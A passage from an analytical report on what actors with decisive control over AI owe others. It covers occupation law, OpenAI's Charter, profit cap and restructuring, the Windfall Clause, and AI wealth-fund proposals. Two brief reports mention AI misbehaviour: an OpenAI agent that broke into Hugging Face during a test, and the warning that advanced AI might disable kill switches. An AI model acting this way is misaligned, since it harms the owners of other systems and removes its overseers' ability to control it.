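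Another weakness of Castle's argument is that it has no obvious limit. Almost any reform might make a country richer and therefore calmer, so an occupier allowed to change whatever affects security could justify almost any change.

### Whether the limit is too strict

The rule against remaking a country protects bad governments as well as good ones. Eyal Benvenisti, a leading scholar of occupation law, told the New York Times that the Hague rules reflect sovereigns' interest in keeping their power, property and institutions. Bremer's changes to Iraq's penal code removed provisions that the dictatorship had used for repression. The Allies also remade Germany and Japan after 1945, and few people now think they should have preserved Nazi law.

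Fox replies that those cases are exceptional. He counts nineteen occupations by individual states or alliances since 1945, excluding UN missions, and only four of them thoroughly remade a country as a liberal democracy: those of Germany, Japan, Austria and Iraq. The Allies justified their reforms partly by a right of conquest that international law no longer recognises. In 1949 the United States proposed wording for the Geneva Convention that would have given occupiers almost unlimited power to change laws, but other states rejected it.

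He does not object to rebuilding a country after a war, but he thinks no state should decide on its own to do it. States do not trust each other to judge when reform is needed, because they fear that reform will be used as a pretext. If the Security Council must approve a plan first, other governments can debate its aims and reject the worst parts. This is a real safeguard, but it leaves out the people whose country will change, and any of the five permanent members can veto a plan that does not suit it.

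In Resolution 1546, the Council also set 30 June 2004 as the deadline for ending the occupation, dissolving the CPA and restoring Iraq's full sovereignty. Bremer handed over power two days early. Iraqis held elections and wrote a constitution only after that, and American troops stayed until 2011. Most of the CPA's orders remained in force until Iraqis chose to repeal them. So although the occupation ended on time, Bremer's choices outlasted his authority, including some that were not an occupier's to make.

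### Control over AI and control over territory

The lawyers cited here were writing about armies, and the comparison with AI is this report's own. It fits best where an AI's holder has taken over work that a government used to do. If a company's AI ran a country's power grid, payments and hospitals, and the government could no longer run them without it, the company's position would resemble Uganda's in Ituri. A company that only sold the country useful software would be more like the troops at Kisangani airport. Because an occupier's duties grow with its control, an AI holder's duties could begin long before its control became decisive.

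The comparison also limits when this ground for a duty applies. An army becomes an occupier by exercising authority, not by being strong enough to do so. A holder of decisive control could impose its will on everyone, but if it left governments free to look after their own people, it would not have taken their place. It might still have a duty to help because it was able to or had promised to.

Actors who hold decisive control will be tempted to deny it. Eviatar notes that foreign armies have rarely declared themselves occupiers. An AI company would probably describe itself as a mere supplier. The law of occupation uses the facts to determine whether an army is an occupier, whatever the army calls itself. It would be sensible to judge control over AI in the same way, by who can actually make or reverse a decision, whatever the contract says.

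The most useful idea to borrow is to pair a duty to stabilise a country with a ban on remaking it. A holder could protect a country's hospitals from attack and keep its electricity on without choosing its tax rates or its constitution. Cheap AI labour could still transform the economy without any decree like Bremer's. The ban could not prevent that, but it could stop the holder from dictating how the country responded. Any exceptions would have to be specific and agreed beforehand, or the holder could use Castle's argument to justify whatever it liked.

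Temporary trusteeship is harder to apply to AI. An occupier can withdraw its army and hand power to a local government, but a company that switched off systems a country depended on might do more harm than if it stayed. It would first have to give local people the training and means to run the systems, or help them find another supplier. A trustee also needs someone to answer to. Uganda had to face a court, and the Security Council could set an end date in Iraq because the United States agreed to it instead of using its veto. Nobody could force a holder of decisive control to accept such a date, so it would have to bind itself before it gained that much power.

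## OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity

A company that might one day gain decisive control can promise beforehand how it will use that control, while courts and governments can still enforce the promise. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has made such promises since it began as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015. In an early email, which critics quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, future chief executive Sam Altman suggested an arrangement in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit".

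OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has kept this mission but has repeatedly changed what it promises to do to achieve it.

### What the Charter promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also wrote that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put someone else's interests before their own. The commitment to benefit everyone is a positive duty that grows with OpenAI's influence, so it would be greatest if OpenAI gained decisive control. But OpenAI did not specify how much anyone would receive or what would count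 as undue concentration of power.

OpenAI also made a more unusual commitment, often called the assist clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It made this commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

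Applying that trigger requires someone to estimate the rival's chance of success. Suppose OpenAI put the chance of success within two years at 45% and independent forecasters put it at 60%. OpenAI could keep competing under its own estimate, but would have to stop under the forecasters'. The Charter names no outside judge, so the decision would presumably fall to OpenAI's board. The board could also refuse to stop because it doubted the rival's values, or because it thought OpenAI was just as close to AGI. A company is badly placed to judge such questions impartially when one answer would end its independence.

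Even so, OpenAI was offering to give up a great deal. OpenAI (2019) told investors that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if this reduced or eliminated their payouts. A leading developer that knew its nearest competitor would help could slow down and test its systems properly. But there would then be one fewer independent developer, and OpenAI might have helped the leader gain decisive control. Unless the leader had made firm promises of its own, following the assist clause could break the commitment not to concentrate power.

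### The cap on investors' returns

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff. It created what it called a "capped-profit" company, which the nonprofit controlled. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed limit, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment.

As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million in that round would reach the cap only after the investment returned $1 billion. If it returned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman apparently said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits. With a cap of nine times the investment, the same $3 billion return would give the investor $90 million and the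 nonprofit $2.91 billion.

Some people worried in 2019 that the structure left OpenAI no different from any other AI start-up. Hardly any investment returns a hundredfold, so in most possible futures the first-round cap would have given the nonprofit nothing. But OpenAI's leaders were planning for the unusual future in which AGI made the company enormously rich. They expected that success would create orders of magnitude more value than they owed to investors and employees. In that future the cap would have imposed a very large positive duty. It would have been hard to criticise that duty as too demanding, because the investors had agreed to the cap and would give up money only after making a huge profit.

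### What replaced the cap

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed the plan. After they pressed OpenAI to change it, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

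OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The cap was removed, and OpenAI explains that the Foundation now holds conventional shares, with all stockholders benefiting proportionally from any rise in the company's value. The Foundation's stake was about 26%. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, valued the stake at about $130 billion and said that the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a certain valuation.

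Whether humanity lost by this exchange depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps together would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion. If OpenAI paid out $500 billion in total, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap, but would receive $130 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the cap, but would receive only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if OpenAI paid out about $1.35 trillion.

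This leaves out the Foundation's rights to further shares, and new investors may reduce its percentage. But whatever the exact figures, the Foundation is better off than before if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse off if OpenAI comes to dominate the world economy. A company with decisive control over advanced AI would have that kind of dominance, and this is when other people would depend most on getting a share of its wealth.

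### The attorneys general's conditions

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
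- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires the company to report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission and to give the nonprofit reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. A San Francisco court settles any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

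These conditions are much stronger on safety than on sharing. Somebody now has clear authority to stop a dangerous release, but the Foundation doesn't have to give away a minimum amount each year, and no rule specifies who must benefit.

Critics also doubt that the nonprofit really controls the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Its board did try to assert its authority in November 2023 by using its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

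The company's best answer is that its structure has changed since then. At least two of the Foundation's directors must now stay off the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed another, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board as a nonvoting observer. The committee therefore has members who can challenge the company on technical matters, although most of the Foundation's other directors may still sit on both boards.

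### What the 2026 principles leave out

In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeated the company's mission and promised to resist the concentration of power. He went further than the Charter on this point by saying that democratic processes, and not just AI companies, should settle the key decisions about AI.

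Altman did not repeat that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. He also left out the promise to stop competing and help another project, which Desmarais (2026) noticed at once in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*. The closest replacement is a statement that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more situations than the earlier promise because it does not depend on a rival being ahead, but Altman did not commit OpenAI to doing what he predicted it would need to do.

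OpenAI has since shown some willingness to hold back. In August 2026 it said it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. The slowdown followed a July test in which one of its AI agents broke into the open-source platform Hugging Face. In November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to AI capability. Neither step would oblige OpenAI to help a competitor that was about to win.

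It is unclear whether the assist clause still applies. Altman did not say that his principles replaced the Charter, which OpenAI has kept on its website. The Delaware conditions require the company to use the Charter's principles, so Jennings or her successor could argue that the clause is still in force. The California memorandum is weaker. It requires the company only to publish the Charter, though it describes the Charter as containing the principles the company will use. However, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers in June that the five new principles guide its work.

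There is a reasonable argument for dropping the clause. In a blog post that April, which Desmarais quotes, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and said the answer was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, putting all of the second-placed developer's resources behind the first would be dangerous. But he did not give this as his reason for leaving the clause out, and the argument also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

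### What the Foundation has given so far

At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), this made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year, or roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held in December.

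That comparison is a little unfair. The Foundation started the year with only about $14 million and did not receive its new stake until late October. It can use shares to fund grants only if it sells them or the recipients accept them. The company also isn't earning profits that it could pass on. It is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, according to a report by The Information cited in CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

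The Foundation's giving has grown quickly since then. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, initially for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI. It set no deadline, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion of this over the next year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

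The Foundation is therefore ahead of its one-year target, at least in grants approved. But at $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend the $25 billion, and $1 billion is only 0.6% of its holding. American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation does not count as a private foundation, but if it did, it would have to pay out over $8 billion a year.

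Many of the recipients are in one rich country, the United States. In October 2026 the Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, all American (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The previous year's $40.5 million round also went to American groups. Medical research could help people anywhere if they can get the resulting treatments, and the Foundation says it also supports work to bring medical advances to more people. The company has separately offered $1 billion in subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and support, starting with American water, power and banking services and extending later to partner countries.

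OpenAI would object to judging its promise by grants alone. Altman's main plan for benefiting humanity is to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", and the company has also proposed a public wealth fund. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP that whether the product serves humanity is as important as where the money goes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept affordable sales as one way to meet everyone's claim to benefit. But successful companies normally sell useful products at prices people can pay, so the promise would add very little if doing that were enough to keep it.

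The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. Critics sometimes cite this drop, but it is weak evidence of a lost mission because most of the staff had moved to the new company. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Orson Aguilar, a leader of the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, raised the better question of whether this is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". He was asking who controls the money, which a larger grants budget would not show.

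### Who can enforce a promise to everyone

If you promise to repay a friend, she can demand the money or release you from the promise. Humanity can do neither with OpenAI's promise, so somebody has to act for it. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A farmer in Kenya who thought OpenAI had broken its promise would have to rely on an official elected by Delaware's voters.

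If the attorneys general had not used this power, the nonprofit might have lost control of the company. But someone who can enforce a promise can usually also waive it. The California memorandum can end with both parties' consent, so OpenAI and one state official could together cancel commitments meant to protect people worldwide.

Donors may have a claim too. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, argued in court that it had broken a charitable trust by becoming a for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had donated without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). If Musk had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion.

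In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promise (Fortune, 2026). According to the Daily Journal, Musk had argued that the breach was complete, or at least apparent to him, only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the profit caps. OpenAI answered that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that Musk's lawyers have asked for a separate final judgment so that they can appeal, while the rest of the case, mainly about competition law, continues alongside mediation.

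The dispute over timing would be a problem for anyone trying to enforce a promise like this. OpenAI changed its structure in steps over several years, and each step could seem too small to justify a lawsuit. By the time a donor was sure OpenAI had broken its promise, the deadline for suing over the earlier steps might have passed.

### Whether OpenAI may rewrite its promise

OpenAI can point out that it never promised to keep the same structure. In 2019 it said it might "update our implementation as the world changes" while remaining committed to the mission. It also had good reasons to change, since it might have run out of money and had nothing to share if investors had refused to accept a cap. Altman's principle of adaptability keeps the same freedom for the future, and The Decoder reads it as explicitly reserving the right to change course.

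OpenAI has kept the vague part of its promise and dropped some of the specific parts. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune reviewed, it said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 OpenAI cut its mission statement to a single sentence that mentions neither even distribution nor safety. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits at Tufts University, told Fortune that the change would make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. The attorneys general's conditions largely address his concern, but they do not restore the aim of distributing benefits evenly.

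The profit cap and the assist clause would also require OpenAI to give something up only if AI became extremely powerful. The cap had no effect until the company was extremely valuable, and the assist clause had none until another developer was close to AGI. Other people cannot safely rely on such promises if a company can withdraw them as those conditions approach.

OpenAI can fairly revise a promise it made when it was a small laboratory if somebody independent agrees to the change on behalf of the people who might lose by it. The removal of the cap partly meets this test. Jennings hired an independent financial adviser to examine the exchange, and she and Bonta obtained safety commitments in return, but nobody asked the wider public. The omission of the assist clause does not meet the test, because no outside body is known to have approved it. In the same document, Altman promised to be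 transparent about "when, how, and why" OpenAI's principles change, but he did not mention the clause.

Rewriting a promise also leaves OpenAI's other duties unchanged. If it caused a disaster, took over the work of governments, or could save millions of lives with little sacrifice, it would have reasons to help regardless of what it wrote in 2018. But people would lose details, such as a fixed share of the returns or a deadline for paying it, that they could have used to show that OpenAI had not done enough.

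## The Windfall Clause and public wealth funds

A windfall clause is a contract that obliges a company to give away part of its profits if AI ever makes them enormous. An outside body could sue for the money, so the clause would be harder to escape than OpenAI's profit cap, which the company wrote into its own structure and later removed. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) set out the first detailed version. O'Keefe, who led the project at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, said in a 2019 talk that the clause served Bostrom's "common good principle", that people should develop advanced AI only for the benefit of all humanity. The principle doesn't specify who must pay, how much or when, so the clause would settle those details while courts could still enforce them.

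### What a winner would owe

Any developer could sign the Windfall Clause, even a state or a university, but O'Keefe and colleagues write mainly about private companies. They define a windfall as an annual pre-tax profit of at least about 1% of world output. They found no company that had ever earned that much. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of world output, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned more than 0.1%. They measure profit against world output because a sum that looks huge today might be ordinary in a much larger economy.

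The payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit. In the version that O'Keefe and colleagues use as an illustration, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the slice from there to 1%, 20% on the slice from 1% to 10%, and 50% on anything above that. Suppose that the world produces $100 trillion a year and one company earns 5% of it:

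| Slice of profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.1% of world output | $100 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next 0.9% | $900 billion | 1% | $9 billion |
| Next 4% | $4 trillion | 20% | $800 billion |
| Total: 5% | $5 trillion | | $809 billion |

The company gives away $809 billion, which is 0.809% of world output and about 16.2% of its profit. It keeps almost $4.2 trillion before tax. If its profits fall below 0.1% of world output the next year, it owes nothing.

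The 1% rate raises little money, and big American companies already give away about that share of their profits. The rate is meant to get a company used to paying. If the company later claimed that the contract wasn't binding, a court could also treat the early payments as evidence that it had meant to be bound.

### Who would get the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients of the windfall. The first is a fund whose managers, experts in fields such as public health and economics, would pay for the projects that most improved people's lives. They could not approve grants that mainly benefited their own countries. The second is a fund that would use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals. The third, the Windfall Trust, would make every living person an equal beneficiary.

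If the Windfall Trust divided $809 billion equally, each person would get about $100. If the expert fund spent the same amount only on the 650 million people who go hungry, it would have more than $1,200 for each. It could also choose projects such as malaria prevention, which the charity evaluator GiveWell has found does more good per dollar than handing out cash. But people could hold the Trust to account more directly than the fund. The Kenyan farmer who has to rely on Delaware's attorney general to enforce OpenAI's promise would be a beneficiary of the Trust, and could in principle take its trustees to court.

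### Why a company should promise early

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that most people would gain from an agreement to share the proceeds of advanced AI, because nobody yet knows who will create it. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has billions, so it makes sense to give up part of a possible fortune as insurance against getting nothing. The paper applies the same reasoning to power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than take a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. The Windfall Clause provides this insurance only for money, not for power.

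Promising to share a distant and unlikely gain also costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when annual world output might be $268 trillion. If it succeeded, it would owe about $488 billion a year. After discounting future payments by 10% a year and allowing for the 99% chance of owing nothing, they put the cost of the promise today at about $650 million. For comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the biggest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year. If the imagined company's chance of success rose to 20%, the promise would cost about $13 billion, so the companies most likely to win have the most reason to refuse.

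O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise can be valuable to the public even though it costs a company little, because shareholders and the public should value the future differently. At their discount rate, a dollar in 2060 is worth just over one cent to an investor in 2019, but the people alive in 2060 will need it as much as anyone needs a dollar now.

Waiting until the money arrives is also risky, because the people meant to benefit may have no enforceable claim to it. The Belgian company Union Minière made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he did not want to draw attention to how much the company had made. The company and the governor settled the matter without the Congolese,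 who had no claim they could enforce.

Bostrom and colleagues add that a very rich actor could help everyone by giving away a small share of its wealth. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. Under the illustrative brackets, a company earning that 5% would owe roughly $6,400 a year for each person alive in 2018. A state might become so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody on earth an excellent life. Whether it gave 0.1% or nothing would then matter far more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10%. Bostrom and colleagues call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a very small quantity.

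This is a strong reply to the complaint that a duty to share demands too much, but it does not show that the winner will share. An actor that doesn't care about outsiders will give them nothing, however cheap giving becomes, so an early contract is useful. Giving away 0.1% also doesn't reduce the winner's power much.

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that fairness requires giving everyone a share of the gains from AI, because everyone shares the risk. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be in danger if someone built a dangerous superintelligence, so she should benefit if all goes well. This argument covers even people who have no claim based on contributing to AI, such as a baby on a remote island. But a share of the gains is poor compensation for the worst outcome, since nobody would survive to receive it. The girl might also prefer that nobody took the risk.

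### Whether competitors would sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine whether companies racing to build advanced AI would want such a clause. In the model, which builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, each company has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the winner is the company with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. Enmity, also a number from 0 to 1, measures how much companies mind losing. At 0, they would be as happy for a rival to win as to win themselves, and at 1, a rival's victory would be as bad as the disaster.

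Suppose two companies are competing, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader wants to be safe, but if it slows down too much, its rival will cut corners and overtake it. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity, or 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of getting the prize. Accepting defeat is worth the same to the rival, because it gets half the value of the leader's 40% chance. The leader therefore stays ahead, with a 60% chance of disaster.

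Now suppose that both have pledged half of the prize to good causes, and that each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The rival has less to gain by overtaking, because it would keep only half the prize and would value the leader's donations even if it lost. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.72. Its expected payoff also rises, from 0.4 to about 0.65 of the full prize, because the lower risk of disaster is worth more to it than the money it gives away. With pledges of about 65%, the leader could be completely safe.

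In a typical version of the model, companies that don't yet know who is ahead would rather pledge the entire prize than nothing if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. They favor the pledge more strongly when the race is more dangerous, for example because more companies have joined it. Bova and colleagues also find that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, though the leader would prefer a smaller pledge.

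The result depends on some generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. In the model, every company also believes it would lose everything in a disaster, but some real companies may doubt that. Many shareholders would value a donated dollar at much less than 60 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues' rates are also far lower than the pledges that work best in the model. If the two companies in the example had pledged 16.2% of the prize, the leader's safety would have risen only from 0.40 to 0.46.

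In the model, a company close to decisive control has the least reason to pledge. If the leader were ahead by 0.45 instead of 0.2, it could maintain safety of 0.9 without any clause, so it could expect 0.9 of the prize. If it had pledged everything, it would be completely safe but would value the donations at only 0.8, so it would rather withdraw. With a lead of 0.5 or more, it could be completely safe without a pledge, and any pledge would only cost it money. The model also ends when someone wins, so even where it shows that companies would want to make the promise, it cannot show that the winner would keep it.

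### Shareholders, loopholes and power

Company directors normally have to act in their shareholders' interests, and giving away $809 billion does not obviously serve those interests. Delaware's courts usually trust directors to judge whether a gift will help the company, for instance by improving its reputation, but they expect the gift to be reasonable. They have used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10% of a company's taxable income, as a rough guide.

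O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by what it was likely to cost when the company made it. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options in 2005, the year it was valued at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That sum would have been absurd pay for running a small company, but nobody could have been sure in 2005 that the options would be worth so much. O'Keefe also said in his talk that courts had upheld company giving in all seven cases where shareholders challenged it. The argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so directors would have a stronger defense if they signed early. Shareholders would generally have three years from the signing to sue.

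A company might also try to hide its profits. The contract could prevent some of this by binding the parent company and counting the profits of all its subsidiaries. If the company sold its AI to a firm that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. It would be harder to stop a company from spending its income on ever more chips and power stations. Such a company could take over much of the world economy while reporting little profit and owing almost nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing the payment on the company's stock market value instead, but then it might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

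Investors may also prefer a competitor that has made no such promise. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a company pay in non-voting shares and sell new investors other shares with a prior claim on the windfall. That would help the company raise money, but the new investors would be paid before humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues worry less that the clause would discourage invention, because it affects only profits so large that few companies plan on them. They also think the public should recover some of what it has spent on research and on training engineers.

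The most serious objection is that the winner could refuse to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall would be among the most powerful actors in the world, and might bribe or threaten judges. They suggest signing the contract in a country with strong courts, giving the recipients part of the company, and letting them use any AI that would help the company in court. These measures could work against a very rich company that still needed customers, banks and the police, but not against a company with decisive control, because no court could make it hand over the money or the AI.

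No major developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause, although OpenAI helped fund the 2020 report. O'Keefe said in 2019 that his team had pitched the idea informally in a few places and heard generally positive reactions. OpenAI's capped-profit structure was the closest thing to a windfall clause.

### Public wealth funds in 2026

A government can tax a company without its agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes have more democratic legitimacy than a private contract and might be easier to enforce. By 2026, American politicians and AI companies were discussing a related idea, the sovereign wealth fund. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) describes this as a government-run fund that invests surplus state revenues.

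In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Roll Call, 2026). The idea appeared in a 13-page paper that Altman called a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Tech Policy Press dismissed the paper as a "policymercial", or marketing presented as policy. Proposing a law did not commit OpenAI to anything, though the company could reasonably answer that a law, unlike its own promise, would also bind its competitors.

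Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would make the largest AI companies hand over half of their stock as a one-time tax. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, which includes data centres and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that a company with other businesses, such as Google's parent, would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business.

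*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates that a yearly dividend of 5% could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the United States has about 340 million people. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money that summer, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay its dividend. In AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), Sanders said the public would lose nothing even if the AI boom collapsed. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the yearly payments would shrink.

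The bill would begin sharing wealth at once, while the Windfall Clause would share none until a company earned windfall profits, which may never happen. The bill would also give the public some control. Sanders told Roll Call that people need the ability "to stand up and say no", and a commission of seven would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

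Leddy quotes an objection from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally if it owns part of them. He also points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds on resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders regards AI as a public resource too, because companies built it from humanity's collective knowledge. That may justify a public share, but it does not settle how large the share should be. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that Norway's fund may own no more than 10% of any public company. The danger is also greater than DeHaven's point about neutrality suggests, because a government with half the votes in every leading AI company would itself be much closer to decisive control.

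President Donald Trump has also said he finds the idea of a public stake interesting because it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". The White House had not said how large a stake it wanted or how it would use one, according to Fortune (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into "Trump accounts" for American children. Trump had ordered plans for a general wealth fund in February 2025, but only Congress could create one. Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in June, and TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing.

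### Income without control

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI, classifies such proposals by how much control they give people over the machines and companies that produce the wealth. Philanthropy gives them none. A basic income gives them very little, because the government pays them cash and they can influence companies only by voting for politicians. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state can also vote as a shareholder on their behalf. Under what Trammell and Ho call universal basic capital, people own shares themselves. In the most extreme version, each person could also shut down some of the machines with a "kill switch".

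By this measure, the Windfall Clause is contractually binding philanthropy. Sanders's bill creates a sovereign wealth fund that uses its shareholder votes aggressively, and Bessent's accounts are closer to basic capital, though only for children.

Control matters because workers may lose the power they have now. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike if they were denied the vote. If robots did all the work, a strike would harm nobody, and a government might eventually stop paying people it did not need. Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. But those people live among relatives and voters who expect to grow old themselves. A company or state with decisive control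 might not depend on anyone with such a reason to keep the payments going.

Shares would not necessarily solve this problem, because a shareholder's vote counts only if someone can make the company obey it. The main attraction of a kill switch is that it would not depend on a court. However, Trammell and Ho warn that attaching kill switches to critical infrastructure carries immense risks, and a sufficiently advanced AI system might be able to disable the switches.

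### Who is left out

Sanders justifies his bill by the collective knowledge of humanity, but the fund would pay nothing to the roughly 96% of people who aren't American. If it divided the same $350 billion among everyone in the world, each person would get about $43 a year. American voters would prefer $1,000, which is why O'Keefe thinks governments would spend the revenue from a tax on AI mainly on their own citizens.

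People in poor countries may also lose more from AI than Americans do. Several countries have grown richer by making goods with cheap labour, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that automation could stop others from doing the same. Poor countries' governments could tax AI companies' local sales, but they have no leading developers whose stock they could take. Those that struggle to pay their nurses also cannot afford to buy foreign shares the way Norway does with its oil money.

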